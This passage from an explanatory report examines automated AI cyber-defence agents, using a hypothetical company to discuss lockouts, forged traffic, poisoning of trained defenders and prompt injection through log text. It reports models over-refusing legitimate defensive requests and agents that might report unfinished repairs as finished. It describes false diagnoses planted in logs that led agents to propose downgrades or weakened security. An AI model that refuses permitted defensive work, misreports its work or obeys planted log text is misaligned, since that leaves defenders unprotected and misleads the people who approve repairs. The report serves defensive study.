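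Discarded commands can also let an attack continue. Rice and colleagues added a supervising rule that had full information about which machines were compromised and ordered their restoration. When it sent orders immediately, 61% took effect on KEEP's network and 36% on H-MARL's. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the scores by 173 and 316 points per episode, respectively, against a particularly destructive attacker. As in the cyber range, a defender that counts the orders it has sent as completed will overestimate what it has done.

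Language models face a related problem if their instructions don't let them wait. The language-model defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* had no "sleep" option, an omission meant to keep it active. Rice and colleagues point to a group of 101 actions, out of 499 in one episode, in which the model typically noted that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator would have discarded any such order.

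How well doing nothing works depends heavily on the test. It loses 6,593 points in CAGE 4, compared with 187 for KEEP, yet it came first against the Guided attacker in the cyber range. The CAGE defenders also face scripted attackers that do not study the defender's habits, on networks where every dependency is in the simulator. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained this way on a live network.

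### What a language model may change

A defender trained in CAGE can only pick from a fixed list of actions, but a language model can write anything, so the program around it, called a harness, must control which outputs reach the firewall. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) presents a harness that treats the model as untrusted. Each agent has a manifest, a file listing the actions it may request and the information it must supply. The model investigates with a limited number of searches, then submits a final report in a set format. The harness rejects the report if it is malformed or requests an action not in the manifest.

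A third check would reject any target that never appeared in the telemetry the model had searched, such as a made-up address. Barbieri and colleagues applied this check only to the recorded results, after the experiment. All 13 blocks passed, but the program would not have stopped one that failed.

The experiment consisted of 18 ransomware-style attacks on a small emulated company network. In 13, the agent issued a valid block between 26 and 76 seconds after it began investigating, and the attacker got no further than the first machine. In four, the program rejected the report, and in one the model submitted a valid report that declined to act. All five attacks ran to completion, with seven machines infected and four files stolen. In one rejected case, the model had produced eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The program did nothing,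 because accepting an earlier report would have risked acting on a conclusion the model had since abandoned.

The format check does not test whether a block is proportionate, so a correctly written request to block Fernhollow's main supplier would pass if the manifest includes blocking. The model's judgement was sometimes good. In one trial, the same address carried both the company's monitoring traffic and the attacker's commands, and the model blocked only the port the attacker was using. But every trial contained an attack, so the experiment cannot show how often the agents would block innocent traffic on a normal day. Barbieri and colleagues also left out attacks on the agent's inputs.

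### Planning a recovery

Two other systems, both from 2026, plan the whole response to a break-in. They divide it into six stages (containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service) and aim to complete all six as quickly as possible.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained a fairly small language model to propose several actions, predict the outcome of each, and choose the one expected to lead to the fastest recovery. They tested it on four public collections of recorded incidents. Its plans were up to 23% faster than those of larger general-purpose models, with similar failure rates. Recovery time was scored by actions rather than by the clock. Each action counted as one unit, an action that GPT-5.2 judged superfluous counted as two, and a plan that never reached full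 recovery counted as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its hypothesis about the attack, so its judgments were not fully independent.

This measure does not count disruption. Wiping a server's hard drive counts as one unit, the same as scanning the network for other infected machines. Nobody carried out the plans, so a step received no penalty if it would have broken something absent from the logs. The system also took about 20 minutes to write a plan of five actions.

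The second system tests its commands on a digital twin, an emulated copy of the network, before running them on the real one. If none of its proposed actions passes, it takes no action. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, evaluated the system on a network of about 33 components against three attacks, which they called novice, experienced and expert. It recovered in 90%, 88% and 86% of trials, compared with 72%, 67% and 60% for the best general-purpose models.

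The system was less successful at reconstructing the attacks. In the novice scenario, it initially identified only half of the attacker's steps, and about a fifth of the steps it named had never happened. After it replayed its theory on the twin and compared the results with the real alerts, it identified 60% of the steps. An agent that misses a step may leave the attacker a way back in, and one that invents a step may repair a healthy machine. The high recovery rates suggest that the system can often succeed without a complete account of the attack, but it also writes the commands that check its repairs, so it is partly evaluating its own work.

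Planning took between 80 and 107 minutes, longer than with any of the general-purpose models. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals unopposed, so a defender this slow would have spent most of that time planning before it changed anything. The delay matters less when the defender is rebuilding machines after someone has cut off the attacker. All the commands ran on the twin, which had no staff using it and no forgotten dependencies. None of the three attackers tried to deceive the planner.

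### Refusing to act

An agent can also fail because the model refuses to help. Developers train language models to decline requests that look like hacking, and defenders use many of the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, including 43.8% of those for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none for log analysis.

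The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Claiming permission appeared to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, but only 13.7% of the same requests rewritten without the claim. Training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests with such claims because attackers make them too. This is a problem for defensive agents because their standing instructions will often begin by describing their authority.

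The reported refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and in a sample of 200 answers this method found 50% to be refusals, while human readers found 35%. If the same error applied to system hardening, its true refusal rate would be nearer 31%. Requests were also counted as legitimate only because a defending team in the competition sent them. One refused request was for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a model cannot verify who is asking for such a tool. The three models all date from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

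The study covered single questions from people, who can rephrase or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage inside an agent, which might stop halfway through a repair and still report it as finished, but they did not test any agents. The software around the model can reduce that risk. A program like the one in PocketAgents would log a refusal as a missing report, because the refusal contains no valid request, and could then pass the alert to a person. At Fernhollow, that would mean phoning an administrator in the middle of the night while the attack continued.

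## Changes that lock out the operators or the agent

The administrator who answers that call can help only if she can still sign in, and some defensive actions prevent that. A self-lockout is a change that cuts off access for the people or agent who would have to reverse it. The test is whether the change has disabled any route, account or service needed to undo it.

In an ordinary outage, operators can still tell the agent to undo its change. If Fernhollow's agent isolates the payment server by mistake, the shop loses sales, but an administrator can sign in to the agent's control page and release the server a minute later. If the agent isolates the identity provider, nobody can sign in to the control page to release it, so the outage lasts until somebody finds another way in.

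A self-lockout can happen without causing an outage. If the agent disables both administrators' accounts on a Saturday night, customers can still place orders, and the company may not notice until something else breaks. Lockouts are also rarely total, because someone can usually go to the machine and connect with a cable. The severity of a lockout therefore depends on how long the next-best way in takes.

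### Three lockouts at Fernhollow

The agent can cut off the operators' access to the systems they manage. Suppose an administrator installs updates from home late on a Sunday. The agent detects an unfamiliar address changing settings on one machine after another, which is also what a break-in looks like, so it blocks the address. She reconnects through her phone, and the agent disables her account. Her colleague could restore her access, but the agent has also changed the access policy so that only office computers can open the firewall's settings, and he has to drive in. Neither of them can easily tell whether the agent or an intruder locked them out, since intruders also disable administrators' accounts.

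The agent can also lock itself out. It signs in with its own account, which makes dozens of changes at odd hours, faster than anyone could type. If the agent judges this account suspicious and disables it, the administrators keep their access and can re-enable the account. Until they do, the agent can neither respond to new attacks nor correct its earlier mistakes. If the agent was supposed to lift each temporary block after an hour, those blocks also stay in place. A timer on the firewall would avoid this.

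Finally, repair tools can stop working when a shared service they depend on fails. If the agent isolates the name server to stop the hidden mining program, the firewall still works and the administrators' accounts are still active. But their tools look up the firewall by name, so only an administrator who has written down its numeric address can get in. Losing the identity provider is worse, because no written record can replace it. People who have already signed in lose access one by one as their sessions expire. The agent signs in through the same provider, so it eventually loses access too.

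*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a design for automated containment, lists much the same dangers: accidental account lockouts, quarantining the only name server and cutting off the gateway that handles logins. It treats these as risks to design against and reports no real case. The best accounts of how such a failure unfolds come from incidents on three much larger networks. Those incidents show what makes a lockout hard to repair, but not how often an AI agent would cause one, because people and ordinary automation caused them.

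### CenturyLink, August 2020

CenturyLink, whose network was also called Level 3, carries traffic between many other companies' networks. Its routers, the machines that forward this traffic, use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about available routes. An extension called Flowspec sends firewall rules over the same connections. In *August 30th 2020*, an analysis for the network company Cloudflare, Prince (2020) explains that Flowspec can push a rule across an entire network almost instantly, which helps during an attack but is dangerous if the rule is wrong.

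The faulty rule began as a routine request to block a single address, the same job Fernhollow's agent does. CenturyLink told its customers that one of them had made the request, according to Medina and Kesavan in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*. CenturyLink entered the rule with wildcards, which match anything, instead of the address. The filters meant to catch such errors failed, and the rule blocked BGP itself.

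The routers then probably entered a loop. A router that applied the rule lost its BGP connections, and because the rule had arrived over those connections, it lapsed when they closed. The router reconnected, received the list of rules again, worked down it to the faulty one, and cut itself off again. Prince inferred this loop from outside the company, as did Medina and Kesavan.

According to CenturyLink's ticket, which customers forwarded to the Outages mailing list (2020), the trouble began at 10:04 GMT. Staff had narrowed the fault to BGP by 13:19 and deployed a configuration change by 14:46. CenturyLink later said the fix was a network-wide change that blocked the faulty rule. Alarms were still clearing at 15:31, and CenturyLink warned that some customers might have to reset their equipment. Medina and Kesavan put the outage at nearly five hours, although the start and end times they give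 are about five and a half hours apart.

Cloudflare saw worldwide traffic fall by 3.5%. Many customers could not avoid the outage by switching to another carrier, because CenturyLink's routers kept advertising routes those customers had withdrawn, so traffic still went to a network that dropped it.

The reason the repair took so long is less certain. Prince suggests that the flood of routing messages overloaded the routers and made it hard for staff to log in, but he labels this speculation. Other carriers disconnected from CenturyLink during the outage, apparently at its request, which would have reduced the load. Three days later, in the mailing-list exchange *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, one participant found the public explanation incomplete and unclear. Lewis (2020) replied that the company's own people might not fully understand what had happened.

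### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost the network path they used to manage their systems when a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's whole backbone, the fibre network that links its data centres. The command was meant to check the backbone's spare capacity. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands and should have stopped this one, but the tool had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

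An automatic safety measure then made the failure worse. Facebook's name servers sit in smaller facilities around the world, and each one advertises its address to the internet through BGP. If a name server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its advertisement, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. This is sensible when one facility has a problem and the others can take over. But when the backbone went down, all the name servers withdrew their advertisements at once. They were still running, but nobody could find them or anything else at Facebook. A defensive agent that isolates every machine it can't contact could fail the same way if its own connection is faulty.

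The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of the name servers broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for emergencies, was also down, though Facebook does not explain why. The company sent people to the sites, but getting in and changing the routers took time because Facebook designs its buildings to keep intruders out and its routers to resist modification even by someone with physical access.

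After the backbone came back up, the engineers had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded equipment. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* puts the outage at almost six hours and lists WhatsApp, Instagram and Oculus among the affected services.

### Rogers, July 2022

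The longest of the three outages began with a clean-up of configuration files at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company. During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff deleted a filter that had limited how much routing information some routers passed to the core of the network. The core routers had no limit of their own, and the excess crashed them within minutes. Mobile phones, home internet and business lines all depended on the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, including the operator of a national payment system.

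Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024), a consultants' report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, reconstructs the events of that day.

| Hours and minutes after the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Staff delete the filter at 4:43 in the morning, Eastern time |
| 0:15 | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
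| 1:17 | Rogers' technology chief tells two rival carriers of the outage and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| 2:07 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| About 5:00 | Rogers sends its remote sites SIM cards from other carriers so that staff can talk to one another |
| About 14:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15:49 | A first group of subscribers has service again |
| 26:17 | The outage ends |

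More than half of that time went on finding the cause. The management network ran over the core that had failed, and the operations centre had no link from another carrier. Engineers could not read the error logs on the failed routers until someone had physically reached them. Staff who might have compared notes carried Rogers phones. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and its engineers at first suspected the wrong one. (They had not set the routers to restore earlier settings automatically, though Xona Partners could not say whether that would have helped.)

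Fernhollow could therefore take the inexpensive precaution of sending a copy of the agent's change log to the administrators' phones, over a mobile network that doesn't depend on Fernhollow's systems. If the agent isolated the server that holds the log, the administrators could still see immediately what it had changed. Without the copy, they might have to work that out before they could undo the changes.

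Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk-scoring algorithm took earlier successes into account, so by the sixth phase the rating had dropped to low, which meant no laboratory test or senior approval. But the earlier phases had involved different changes. An organisation would make the same mistake if it let an agent change access policies because the agent had blocked a hundred addresses without causing harm.

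### Keeping a way back in

A separate management network gives administrators a route that doesn't depend on the systems they are repairing. After the outage, Rogers built one with dedicated routers, and at some sites it added connections from other carriers to the equipment's consoles. For Fernhollow, a mobile-data modem wired to the firewall's console would be enough. The modem would need a numeric address and a local password, because a backup that relies on the name server or the identity provider fails when that system does.

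Such hidden dependencies are the main weakness of backup routes, and finding them takes a realistic drill. Rogers's drills before 2022 had not exposed the missing links or the staff's reliance on Rogers phones. Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. The agent also must not have authority over the management network, or it can cut the backup as easily as the main route. The drawback is that an agent that has disconnected itself can't use the backup either, and has to wait for a person to reconnect it.

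Besides a route into the system, operators need an account that works when they get there. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, has full administrative rights and is exempt from the policies that could block everyone else. Fernhollow would need two kinds. One, at the identity provider, would be outside the agent's reach, so it would still work if the agent disabled both administrators' accounts. It would also need an exemption from the provider's automatic risk rules, which in April 2025 blocked an administrator whose credentials Microsoft had wrongly flagged. The other would be a local account on the firewall, for when the identity provider is down. Either account could easily become unusable through neglect, for example if someone changes the password without updating the copy in the safe, or if the confirmation code goes to the phone of a person who left last year.

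Never-block lists are meant to prevent lockouts by naming the addresses, machines and accounts that automatic action may not affect. At Fernhollow, the list would include the name server, the identity provider and the administrators' own route. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends deny lists and constraints that agents cannot override. The connector to the firewall has to enforce the list, as it must any other limit on the agent.

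CenturyLink's rule shows how a simple version of this check can fail. A program that compares the address in a request with a list of protected addresses finds no match if the request contains a wildcard, even though the rule would block every address on the list. The check has to work out everything the rule would affect. Even then, an agent barred from isolating the name server could achieve the same result by editing an access policy so that no other machine may contact it. Lists also go out of date when servers move. The check itself can be faulty too. CenturyLink's filters, Facebook's audit tool and Rogers' review of configuration changes all failed to catch errors they should have caught.

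Vallabhaneni and colleagues would first run each containment action on a digital twin to look for failures that spread. This could reveal an unlisted dependency if the twin includes it. Their published tests measure detection and speed, but not whether the twin catches harmful actions. Their design also attaches an undo script for each action to the analyst's incident ticket. The analyst can run the script with one click, but may be unable to open the ticket after a lockout.

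The fourth safeguard is to prohibit the agent from changing its own permissions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. The rule is meant to prevent the agent from acquiring more authority, and it also stops the agent from accidentally removing the access it needs to correct a mistake. Fernhollow's agent can edit access policies, so the policy that defines its own permissions has to be off limits, as does the never-block list. The agent might still alter its permissions indirectly, by changing the membership of a group from which its account gets its rights or by passing the task to another agent. The guidance partly covers delegation by requiring approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

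The same guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible if an attacker has taken control of the agent, but it is another way for the agent to lose its connection in the middle of a response. Whoever sets this up should decide in advance what happens to the agent's unfinished work.

### Exemptions as a route for intruders

Each of these exemptions also helps an attacker. The agent can't interrupt an intruder working from anywhere on Fernhollow's never-block list, so an attacker who got into an administrator's home computer would be protected by that computer's address. An attacker who took over the emergency account would have full rights and very few restrictions.

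Facebook's defences against intruders slowed its own engineers as they tried to recover from an outage. The company concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from an event it hoped would be rare. That judgement depends on lockouts staying rare, so it is harder to defend for a company that lets an agent change access rules at any hour and has only two people to send to the server room.

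The objection is strongest against broad exemptions. If Fernhollow exempts every address in its office because administrators work there, an intruder on any office computer is safe from automatic blocking. Exempting only the machine that administrators use to reach the firewall limits that protection to one machine. A separate management network can even improve security, since ordinary users and applications normally can't reach it, as Xona Partners point out.

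The agent can still monitor an account that it isn't allowed to block automatically, and can raise an alarm and telephone someone. The base-rate problem almost disappears for emergency accounts, because they are rarely used. If Fernhollow uses its account only for four announced tests a year, any other sign-in means either a real emergency or a break-in, and both justify waking an administrator. Keeping the password in a safe, with no copy on the network, makes the account much harder to steal remotely. But with the exemption, an intruder who gets in anyway keeps an administrator's powers until a person responds.

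The company could forbid the agent to interrupt name lookups but let it block the name server's other connections, including the one the mining program uses to report to its owner. An intruder with full control of the server could still give false answers to lookups and send staff to a fake sign-in page. Isolating the server might then be right despite the outage, but under this rule an administrator would have to make that decision.

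## Forged traffic that triggers harmful blocking

Some of the evidence a defensive agent acts on comes from strangers. Anyone on the internet can send Fernhollow a packet of data or type a wrong password on its sign-in page, and the agent may treat either as a sign of attack. If a certain sign always leads to a block, anyone who can produce that sign can trigger the block, and may be able to choose whom it affects. An attacker could cut off a supplier or the company's own administrators this way without breaking into anything. This weakness predates language models and affects even the simplest fixed rules.

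Attackers can also learn how a defender reacts. NIST warned in its 2007 guide that they may identify a company's detection product by watching which scans trigger which responses. Every automatic block therefore reveals a little about the rule that caused it.

### How a provoked block differs from a false alarm

The thousand or so wrong blocks a day in the earlier Fernhollow example are accidents, so their number stays roughly the same until the traffic or the rule changes. An attacker who provokes blocks with forged traffic can choose how many there are, which customers they affect, and when they happen, such as on the busiest day of the year.

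An attacker could send Fernhollow 5,000 hostile packets in a day, each with a different customer's address forged as the sender. The detector would catch 99% of them, and the firewall would block 4,950 customers on top of the usual thousand wrong blocks. Yet the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, would rise from 2% to 83%, because the packets would be hostile. Neither precision nor the false-positive rate counts the customers blocked because their addresses were forged. A vendor's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how its product would behave under this kind of attack.

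A trial in detect-only mode is not much better, because it would miss this problem unless somebody happened to be forging traffic that week.

### False sender addresses

The sender's computer fills in the source address on each packet, much as a letter writer fills in the return address on an envelope. Firewalls rely on this kind of information. NIST notes that a detector can stop traffic by reconfiguring a firewall only if the firewall can recognise that traffic by features such as addresses and port numbers.

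The trade magazine Network Computing used the internet provider AOL to illustrate the danger. If a company's detector blocks the sender of a certain type of packet, an attacker could forge several thousand of these packets so that they appear to come from every address AOL owns. The detector would then block AOL's customers.

The established defence is to block an address only after its user has shown that they can receive replies there. Most web and email traffic begins with an exchange in which the server replies to the stated address and waits for an answer that depends on the reply. A forger elsewhere on the internet normally doesn't see the reply and so cannot answer it. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, an undated article on intrusion prevention, advises against blocking addresses in response to traffic outside an established connection, warning that anyone who does so is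 "asking for a denial of service".

The firewall can still drop the suspicious packet, which doesn't harm the person whose address the attacker forged. But dropping packets at Fernhollow's firewall doesn't stop a flood of them from filling the line that leads to it. NIST describes sensors that limit how much bandwidth one type of traffic may use. That keeps other services running but also restricts legitimate users of the limited one. Name lookups, for instance, mostly travel outside established connections, so a limit on them could slow everyone trying to find Fernhollow's shop.

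A completed connection doesn't identify a person either. An attacker who shares a genuine address with many other people, as on a mobile network, can misbehave until the firewall blocks that address for everyone. A never-block list could protect the addresses of Fernhollow's main suppliers, but it can't include every customer.

Network Computing also recommends short blocks, because internet providers often reassign addresses and a long block may end up affecting the address's next user. Short blocks help less against forged traffic than against accidental blocking, since a forger can trigger a new block as soon as the old one expires.

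### Failed logins that lock out the real user

Many systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing. NIST lists thresholds for failed sign-in attempts among the settings that administrators can adjust. An attacker can trigger the lock without forging a source address, using only the user name, which is often an email address that suppliers and customers know. Enough wrong guesses on both of Fernhollow's administrator accounts would lock out the only two people who could repair the damage.

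A defensive agent can make this worse, because an account it disables stays disabled until an administrator restores it, whereas an ordinary lock often expires after some minutes. In the first example, the failed sign-ins to the finance clerk's account showed that someone was attacking it, but not that anyone had got in. Blocking the foreign address was a reasonable response to that evidence, but disabling the account would have let a stranger's failed sign-ins stop the clerk from working in the morning.

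The usual alternative is to limit the rate of sign-in attempts. If the identity provider accepts ten guesses an hour for an account, an attacker gets 87,600 a year. A password of eight random lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so guessing it would take more than a million years on average. But the attacker could try the thousand most common passwords in just over four days, so the limit protects only people who have chosen reasonably good passwords.

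Slowing logins after repeated failures on an account does not stop an attacker with a stolen password, which works on the first attempt. It also misses an attacker who tries one common password on each of Fernhollow's two hundred accounts, because no single account collects enough failures. Counting failures by source address instead of by account catches that attacker, unless the guesses come from many addresses.

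A limit on the whole account can also become a lockout. If an attacker uses up all ten guesses every hour, the clerk can't get in even with the right password. The identity provider could avoid this by exempting devices she has signed in on before, though that wouldn't help when she gets a new laptop. Fernhollow also checks each person's phone when they sign in, so a guessed password alone isn't enough, and the company has less reason to lock accounts.

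### Forged entries in log files

Some older blocking tools read the logs that other programs write instead of examining the traffic itself. They look for lines that record failed sign-ins, copy the address from each line and tell the firewall to block it. But part of a log line may come from the visitor. For example, a sign-in page might record the user name exactly as someone typed it. If the tool can't distinguish the visitor's text from the program's own, a visitor can make it look as though a different address had failed to sign in. The tool then blocks someone who never contacted the company.

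The general name for this flaw is log injection. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, say it arises when systems record untrusted input without properly cleaning or encoding it. Attackers often use it to hide their actions by adding misleading entries or cutting real ones short, which corrupts audit trails and hampers investigators. When a tool blocks addresses based on the same log, the flaw can also cause an outage.

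Requiring an established connection doesn't prevent this attack, because the visitor's connection is genuine and the false address is in the text the visitor supplies. The remedy is to clean that text, store it in a separate field, and let the tool take addresses only from the field that the server fills in. This should protect a tool that follows a fixed rule, but text inside a correctly formatted field can still mislead a language model. The remedy also doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine that writes the log.

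### Tampering with what a trained defender observes

Researchers have tested defensive agents trained by trial and error against attackers who can feed the agents false readings. These readings can corrupt the agents' training (poisoning) or mislead them once they are in use (evasion).

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), the attacker could alter the training data directly. One attack reversed the sign of rewards, so good actions looked bad and bad ones looked good. Another made one healthy machine appear compromised and one compromised machine appear healthy. The attacker in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) also introduced false readings, but couldn't see the defender's model and trained a substitute using the part of the network it could see. A defender that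 acts on such readings may isolate a healthy machine, which does the same harm as blocking it in response to forged traffic.

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, consider direct tampering with the defender's data unrealistic, because an organisation can protect its logs and traffic with measures such as encryption. Their attacker cannot edit that data or take over the equipment that controls the network. However, it has remote-control software with high privileges on some machines, which it uses to imitate ordinary work, such as sending files, or to make other users' tasks fail. The defender then receives an accurate record of misleading activity. Encryption does not prevent this, because the activity is misleading before it is recorded.

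Molina-Markham and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of ten machines, where the attacker was trying to steal sensitive data. The defender could isolate a machine or move it into a decoy network. When the attacker didn't try to deceive the defender, it usually stole something, but the best defenders learned to trap it in the decoy network, where it stole fake data. When the attacker mixed in normal-looking activity, a defender with the same algorithm and settings failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker took the real data most of the time. The paper shows this result in a graph but doesn't give a percentage.

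Molina-Markham and colleagues present the test as an illustration, and it is a fairly weak one. The defenders were fragile even without deception. With one algorithm, at one of its settings, the attacker stole the real data most of the time. Because the test measured stolen data, it supports the claim that an attacker can spoil a defender's judgement, but not the stronger claim that an attacker can choose which machine the defender isolates, which they name as a possible goal.

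Burbano addresses that stronger claim in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on steering autonomous defenders. The paper assumes an attacker with even more access, who has already compromised part of the defence agent. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker in a later version of this work can alter or create logs and alerts at will. Burbano formally analyses how such an attacker could use the defences for their own purposes. He aims to identify the components that would give an attacker the greatest advantage, so that defenders can strengthen those first. The paper's summary gives no success rate.

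Both attackers therefore start from inside the network, and getting there is much harder than typing wrong passwords. A company with an intruder in its network already has serious problems, but a misled defender could add to them by isolating healthy machines while the intruder stays connected.

Retraining can help. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) tested a trained system that manages the inspection of security alerts to keep the queue from growing too long. The system withstood an attacker that had learned to generate alerts against it surprisingly well. The researchers then exploited assumptions in the system's model of its task and found another attack strategy that overwhelmed it. After they retrained the system on that strategy, it withstood the attack, and they found no other harmful strategies, though another search might find one they missed.

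Defenders can also fail badly when nobody falsifies their readings. In *Trident* (2026), an attacker that planned with a small language model and learned from experience cut the defenders' reward by more than 99% in the CyberWheel simulator. It learned to avoid decoys without being told to. Scores against CAGE's scripted attackers therefore probably overstate how well defenders perform.

### Waiting for a second source

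An agent can also require corroboration from an independent source before it acts. This works very well against accidents. If two detectors each misjudge 0.1% of Fernhollow's ordinary connections, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same connection once in a million. Wrong blocks would then fall from a thousand a day to about one.

A forger can defeat that arithmetic with a single packet if both detectors read the same sender address. For this purpose, two sources are independent only if the attacker would have to deceive each one separately. The firewall's log and an intrusion sensor's log of the same packet therefore count as one source. The identity provider's records and the security software on the clerk's laptop are much closer to independent.

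The company's own records can also serve as a second source. NIST describes detection systems that use a list of what each server runs, or the results of vulnerability scans, to judge whether an attack could succeed. Those records would be hard for an outsider to forge. If Fernhollow's web server doesn't run the program an attack targets, the agent has little reason to block anyone. But an attacker who knows or guesses what the server runs can forge an attack on one of those programs.

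Corroboration is weaker against an attacker who is already inside. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls some of the machines and can drop, delay, replay or invent part of the telemetry to keep the defender unsure what is happening. If Fernhollow's agent waits for a second source before blocking, an intruder could disable that source and continue the attack. Requiring corroboration also lets some attacks through when nobody is tampering with the telemetry. If two detectors each catch 99% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will catch about 98%, and an attack that only one of them can detect will never be blocked automatically.

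When the sources disagree, the agent can pass the decision to a person, but an attacker can exploit that too. *ConfGuard* (2026), a safeguard for language-model agents that plan machinery maintenance, escalates to a human when it detects an attack. The paper notes that an attacker who can't change the agent's decision may still be able to force an escalation, which stops the agent from doing useful work, and it treats this as a separate attacker goal.

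In 2007, NIST described a similar tactic against human analysts, called "blinding". The attacker sets off many alerts at once so that the alerts for the real attack go unnoticed. Many sensors can recognise common blinding tools, warn an administrator once and ignore the rest of the activity. This produces fewer alerts, but the sensor might also ignore a real attack that resembles the blinding traffic.

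Fernhollow's customers would still be better off with needless phone calls to an administrator than with 4,950 wrong blocks. The agent could group the alerts into one call, which two administrators could handle even at night. Whoever answered would then have to decide about thousands of addresses at once, and the real attack might be among them.

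## Log text that misleads language-model agents

Storing a visitor's text in a separate field stops a rule-based tool from mistaking it for an address. This protects a language model less, because the model reads that field along with everything else. An instruction in the text, or a convincing explanation of what has gone wrong, may change what the model does next. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection without a password or a badly formatted log, just by doing something that the system records.

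### Evidence that outsiders write

When someone visits Fernhollow's shop, their browser sends the address of the requested page and a description of itself, and the web server copies both into its log. The identity provider records whatever user name someone types. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for investigating intruders in cloud systems, gives the names of stored files as another example of such text, since whoever uploads or requests a file can choose its name. Security teams want to keep this text because attacks often show up in these fields.

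The harness then puts these log lines into the same text as the model's standing instruction. Developers can label the log lines, but the labels are also text, and the model has no separate input for material it should examine but not obey. As a result, agents that sort alerts cannot reliably tell evidence from instructions, according to Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026.

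AI systems that read web pages or email have the same problem, but Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs are a worse case. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page needs the AI to visit it, whereas a security log records the attacker's traffic automatically. Much of what a security team examines is hostile, so nobody can assume that it is harmless. A single request can also contain both an attack and the text meant to make the model overlook it.

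Some planted text reaches an agent without passing through the company's own logs. Security software often looks up a suspicious address in a threat-intelligence feed, where other organisations and volunteers describe addresses they have seen in attacks. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* that an attacker could submit a description containing instructions for a model. The description would stay in the feed until an unrelated event led an agent to look up the address.

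### Overriding the task or supplying a false diagnosis

An attacker can use planted log text to order the model to abandon its assigned task and do something else. The attacker can also plant a false explanation of the problem and a harmful remedy. In that case, the model continues its task but presents the attacker's diagnosis as its own conclusion.

Suppose payments start failing at Fernhollow, and text in the log lists the latest version of the payment software as the cause. Returning to the previous version is a common repair, so an agent's proposal to do so would seem reasonable. But going back would also restore any security holes that the update had closed.

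Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) tested whether false diagnoses could mislead agents that find and repair faults in IT systems. They ran two agent designs on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both OpenAI models, with three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service). The simulated attacker could use only each application's public interface and knew nothing about the agent. In about 90% of 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, such as adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting.

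They then took the combination that was easiest to attack and replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard override texts, none of which worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. Pasquini and colleagues think this is because developers train models to resist the familiar overrides. A model has much less reason to reject a plausible diagnosis, since its owner asked it to diagnose the fault.

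The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and cited it as part of the cause, although the attacker's text had not mentioned the version. Anyone asked to approve the repair would have seen a specific report with some accurate details. Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer sees only the agent's account of the evidence.

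Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern when they used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to analyse security logs. Direct orders planted in the logs never made it label an attack as harmless. But without an added defence, it labelled 68% of the attacks harmless when the planted text falsely claimed to come from senior security staff who had already made the decision. That text contained no technical argument.

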